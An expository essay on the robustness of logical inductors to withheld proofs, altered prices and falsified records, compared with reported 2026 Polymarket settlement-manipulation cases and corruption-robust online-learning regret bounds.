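A proof checker can't detect omissions. If a theorem φ never enters the record, and nothing in the record implies it, the inductor treats φ like an unprovable sentence. The probability it assigns to φ still converges, but not to 1, because the traders that keep the inductor from becoming certain of unprovable sentences also keep it from becoming certain of φ.

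Some traders may know that the inductor's forecast for φ is wrong, for example because they have run the short computation that φ describes. But they can never count on being paid, as with the program whose outputs nobody reports. So if someone withholds the outputs of a whole series of programs, the inductor's forecasts for them can stay biased forever, even if each program takes only a second to run.

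### Prices altered for a while, or forever

Suppose all the inputs are true and complete, but someone alters the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on finitely many days, a property called closure under finite perturbations. In their example, someone sets every price to zero on day 23.

On that day, a trader could buy a thousand shares of "1+1=2" for nothing and make a thousand dollars. But it can do this only once, so its profits stay limited. The proof converts any trader that exploits the altered market into one that would exploit the original. The new trader has the altered prices written into its code and places the same orders as the old one on all later days. The two traders' total wealth never differs by more than a fixed amount.

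In the theorem, the prices on all other days stay the same. A real machine might read the altered prices as part of its history and compute different prices afterwards. The algorithm would recover from this too, because the pool of traders might gain more than usual on the altered days, but only a finite amount, and the usual limit of 2⁻ⁿ dollars a day would apply afterwards.

The criterion tolerates altered prices on finitely many days, but an endless series of alterations can break it. If someone sets the price of "1+1=2" to 50 cents on every thousandth day, a trader who buys whenever the price is well below a dollar makes 50 cents each time. The trader doesn't need to predict the altered days, because its orders can depend on that day's price. Even tiny alterations can break the criterion. If someone holds the price at 1 − 2⁻ⁿ dollars on each day n, a trader can buy 2ⁿ shares a day and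 make a dollar each time without risk.

The theorem doesn't help someone who acts on the price on day 23. It also doesn't prevent steering when forecasts affect outcomes. Take the driver who uses the bridge whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or more, and suppose the forecasts have settled near zero. If someone showed the driver a forecast of 100 per cent for a few weeks, the driver would use the bridge on those days, and the inductor might then settle near 100 per cent on its own.

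Likewise, a single change to the traders' wealth could enrich the trader who bets that taking 10 dollars yields nothing. An agent that doesn't explore might then take 5 dollars forever. In both cases, the prices could meet the criterion throughout.

### The function and the machine

A sentence about "the price of φ on day n" refers to the mathematical function that the algorithm computes. That function's value on day n is fixed, whatever happens to the computer running the algorithm.

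Suppose the function gives "the program goes left today" a price of 0.8001, but a reasoner alters the machine's memory so that the screen shows 0.3. A robot is supposed to carry out the left-or-right program, which has a threshold of 0.8, but it reads the price from the screen.

| | According to the function | On the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Price of "left" | 0.8001 | 0.3 |
| Action | Right | Left |

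The deductive process eventually proves that the program outputs "right", so traders who bet on "left" lose, even though the robot went left. The introspection theorem also still holds, so the inductor assigns probability near 1 to its price being close to 0.8. That is correct for the function, but it doesn't help anyone looking at the screen.

Whether this tampering can make the market fail the criterion depends on what counts as the market. The numbers on the screen can fail it if the tampering never ends, as in the previous examples. Every theorem still holds for the numbers the function defines, but nobody sees those numbers.

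The operator could give the inductor observations of the screen as separate sentences, such as "the screen showed 0.3 on day n". The inductor could then learn how often the screen differs from the function and predict someone who reacts to the screen. But this only works if the screen is recorded accurately, so the reasoner could tamper with the recording device instead.

The definition also fits observations awkwardly, because it requires a program that could generate the whole deductive process, and no such program may exist for a stream of real measurements. Garrabrant and colleagues mention the possibility of adding a random bit to the market each day, but they leave the construction out of their paper.

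The same gap exists on the reasoner's side. A car's control program may output "left" while a faulty motor turns the car right. If this happens on one day in a thousand regardless of the forecast, the fault hardly matters, because a 90 per cent forecast that the program will output "left" would become an 89.9 per cent forecast that the car will turn left.

A deliberate fault can do far more harm. Suppose the program always outputs "left", so the price of "left" tends to 1, and someone installs a switch that reverses the steering whenever the price is above 0.5. Every day, the inductor correctly predicts that the program will output "left", but the car turns right. Reading the program's code wouldn't reveal the problem. To predict the car, the inductor needs a description of the program and the switch together. The two combined are a program that does the opposite of its forecast, so the paradox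 resistance theorem applies.

### Two markets with unreliable settlement

Real prediction markets also depend on the records used to settle bets. DL News reported that on 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle Airport near Paris recorded a sharp evening rise in temperature followed by a quick fall. Polymarket used the airport's readings to settle bets on the day's temperature. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* reported that the market had given the airport less than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding a particular temperature, and that an unknown user won about $34,000.

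Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reported that technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station before the agency filed a complaint about tampering. The amount bet on each contract was more than double the usual for April. Michigan Public (2026) reported that local meteorologists had ruled out a natural cause and that the trader had deleted their account. The hairdryer explanation was a guess by people on online forums, and the authorities were still investigating.

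If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the reading without changing the weather. This is like the false log, except that the traders were betting on the recorded reading itself, so even one with a perfect weather model would have lost. One remedy would be to settle bets on the middle reading from three stations, so that a cheat would have to tamper with at least two.

In the second case, traders appear to have moved the price they were betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines a Polymarket contract that pays a dollar if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. After the contract launched in February 2026, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each window. A trader who held the contract could buy or sell Bitcoin just before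 the close to push the final price above or below the starting price.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* treats the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading (about 1,600) as manipulated. The table compares them with normal windows.

| Odds just before the close | What happened | Normal windows | Late push against the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near even | The underdog won | 41% | 65% |
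| 90 to 100% for one side | The favourite lost | 1% | 34% |

Part of the price change disappeared within ten seconds, which suggests that much of the large late trading carried no information, although some of it could have been a response to news. The study identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators because they profited in these windows, but it had no direct evidence of intent. In the manipulated windows, these accounts gained $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The 821 accounts broke even in the rest.

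In the study's model, Bitcoin dealers give less weight to late purchases when they expect more of them to come from manipulators. A manipulator therefore does best by trying to move the price only some of the time. This resembles Hanson and Oprea's result that a manipulator affects the price only to the extent that others can't predict its actions.

Polymarket largely solved the problem in August 2026, when it began settling the contract on an average price. It soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that fitted the study's definition made $7.4 million in manipulated windows. In an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000.

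### How much false feedback a learner can tolerate

Researchers who study online learning have calculated how false feedback affects a learner's regret, which is how much more it loses in total than the best fixed choice would have lost. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, consider a learner that adjusts its choice each round using a report of which direction would reduce its loss. Some of the reports may be false, for any reason, including malice. After T rounds, the regret is at most roughly proportional to

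√T + k,

where k measures the total corruption. This assumes that the learner knows the largest possible size of a true report, and there is an extra penalty if it doesn't.

After 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so a total corruption of 100 only doubles the bound. If instead one report in twenty is false and each false report adds 1 to k, the bound is 600, or 0.06 per round, and it never falls below 0.05 per round however long the learner continues. The learner can therefore recover from corruption that shrinks as a share of all rounds, but not from corruption that stays a constant share.

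An agent that learns only from the actions it takes is in a similar position. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies such agents when an adversary falsifies their payoffs, as in click fraud or fake product ratings. Even a small amount of corruption can mislead standard algorithms. The paper's algorithm limits the damage to about d × C, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe each action and C is the total corruption. With ten features, a total corruption of 100 could reduce the agent's total payoff by about 1,000.

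A learner may also try to infer what an expert wants from the expert's choices. An expert who knew this could choose badly on purpose. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with $O(d)$ Regret* (2026) gives a method whose regret on the honest rounds is at most 14dR + 6C, where R reflects the scale of the problem and C is the total corruption. With d = 10 and R = 1, the limit is 140 without corruption and 440 with C = 50, however many rounds there are. But the learner must know an upper limit on C in advance. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) drops this requirement and measures corruption by the number of rounds in which the expert chooses badly.

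False feedback also affects forecasters that publish a set of likely outcomes and adjust its size after each hit or miss. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual guarantees for this method depend on accurate reports of whether the set contained the outcome. Suppose the forecaster aims to miss 10 per cent of the time, and someone reports misses as hits in 5 per cent of all rounds. If the true miss rate is 15 per cent, the reported rate is 10 per cent, so the forecaster makes no correction.

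Logical inductors tolerate false observations to a similar extent. Their unbiasedness theorems compare average forecasts with the average of the recorded outcomes. If 10 of 10,000 recorded outcomes are false, the average changes by at most 0.001, and the effect vanishes as more true outcomes arrive. If 5 per cent of entries are false forever, the forecasts can be off by 5 percentage points on average without any trader profiting. This applies only to observations, because a single false entry about a computation can eventually contradict a theorem and leave no possible worlds.

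These limits all concern totals or averages over many rounds, and two errors would barely change a total or average of that kind. In Paris, though, two false readings were apparently enough to win $34,000.

A predictor can do better on individual cases if it knows how someone might falsify the data. In *Robust inference and local algorithms*, Mansour describes a game in which an adversary picks from a finite list of ways to alter the observations, and a predictor tries to infer the truth. Mansour and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal strategies for the predictor, even when the adversary sees the true observations before choosing how to alter them.

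How the predictor should use this knowledge depends on the question. Suppose a natural evening spike happens on one day in 10,000, and someone heats the sensor on one day in 100. A forecaster who sees a spike and wants to know the real temperature should be about 99 per cent sure that the reading is false. A forecaster betting beforehand on the official reading should raise the estimated chance of a spike from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent.
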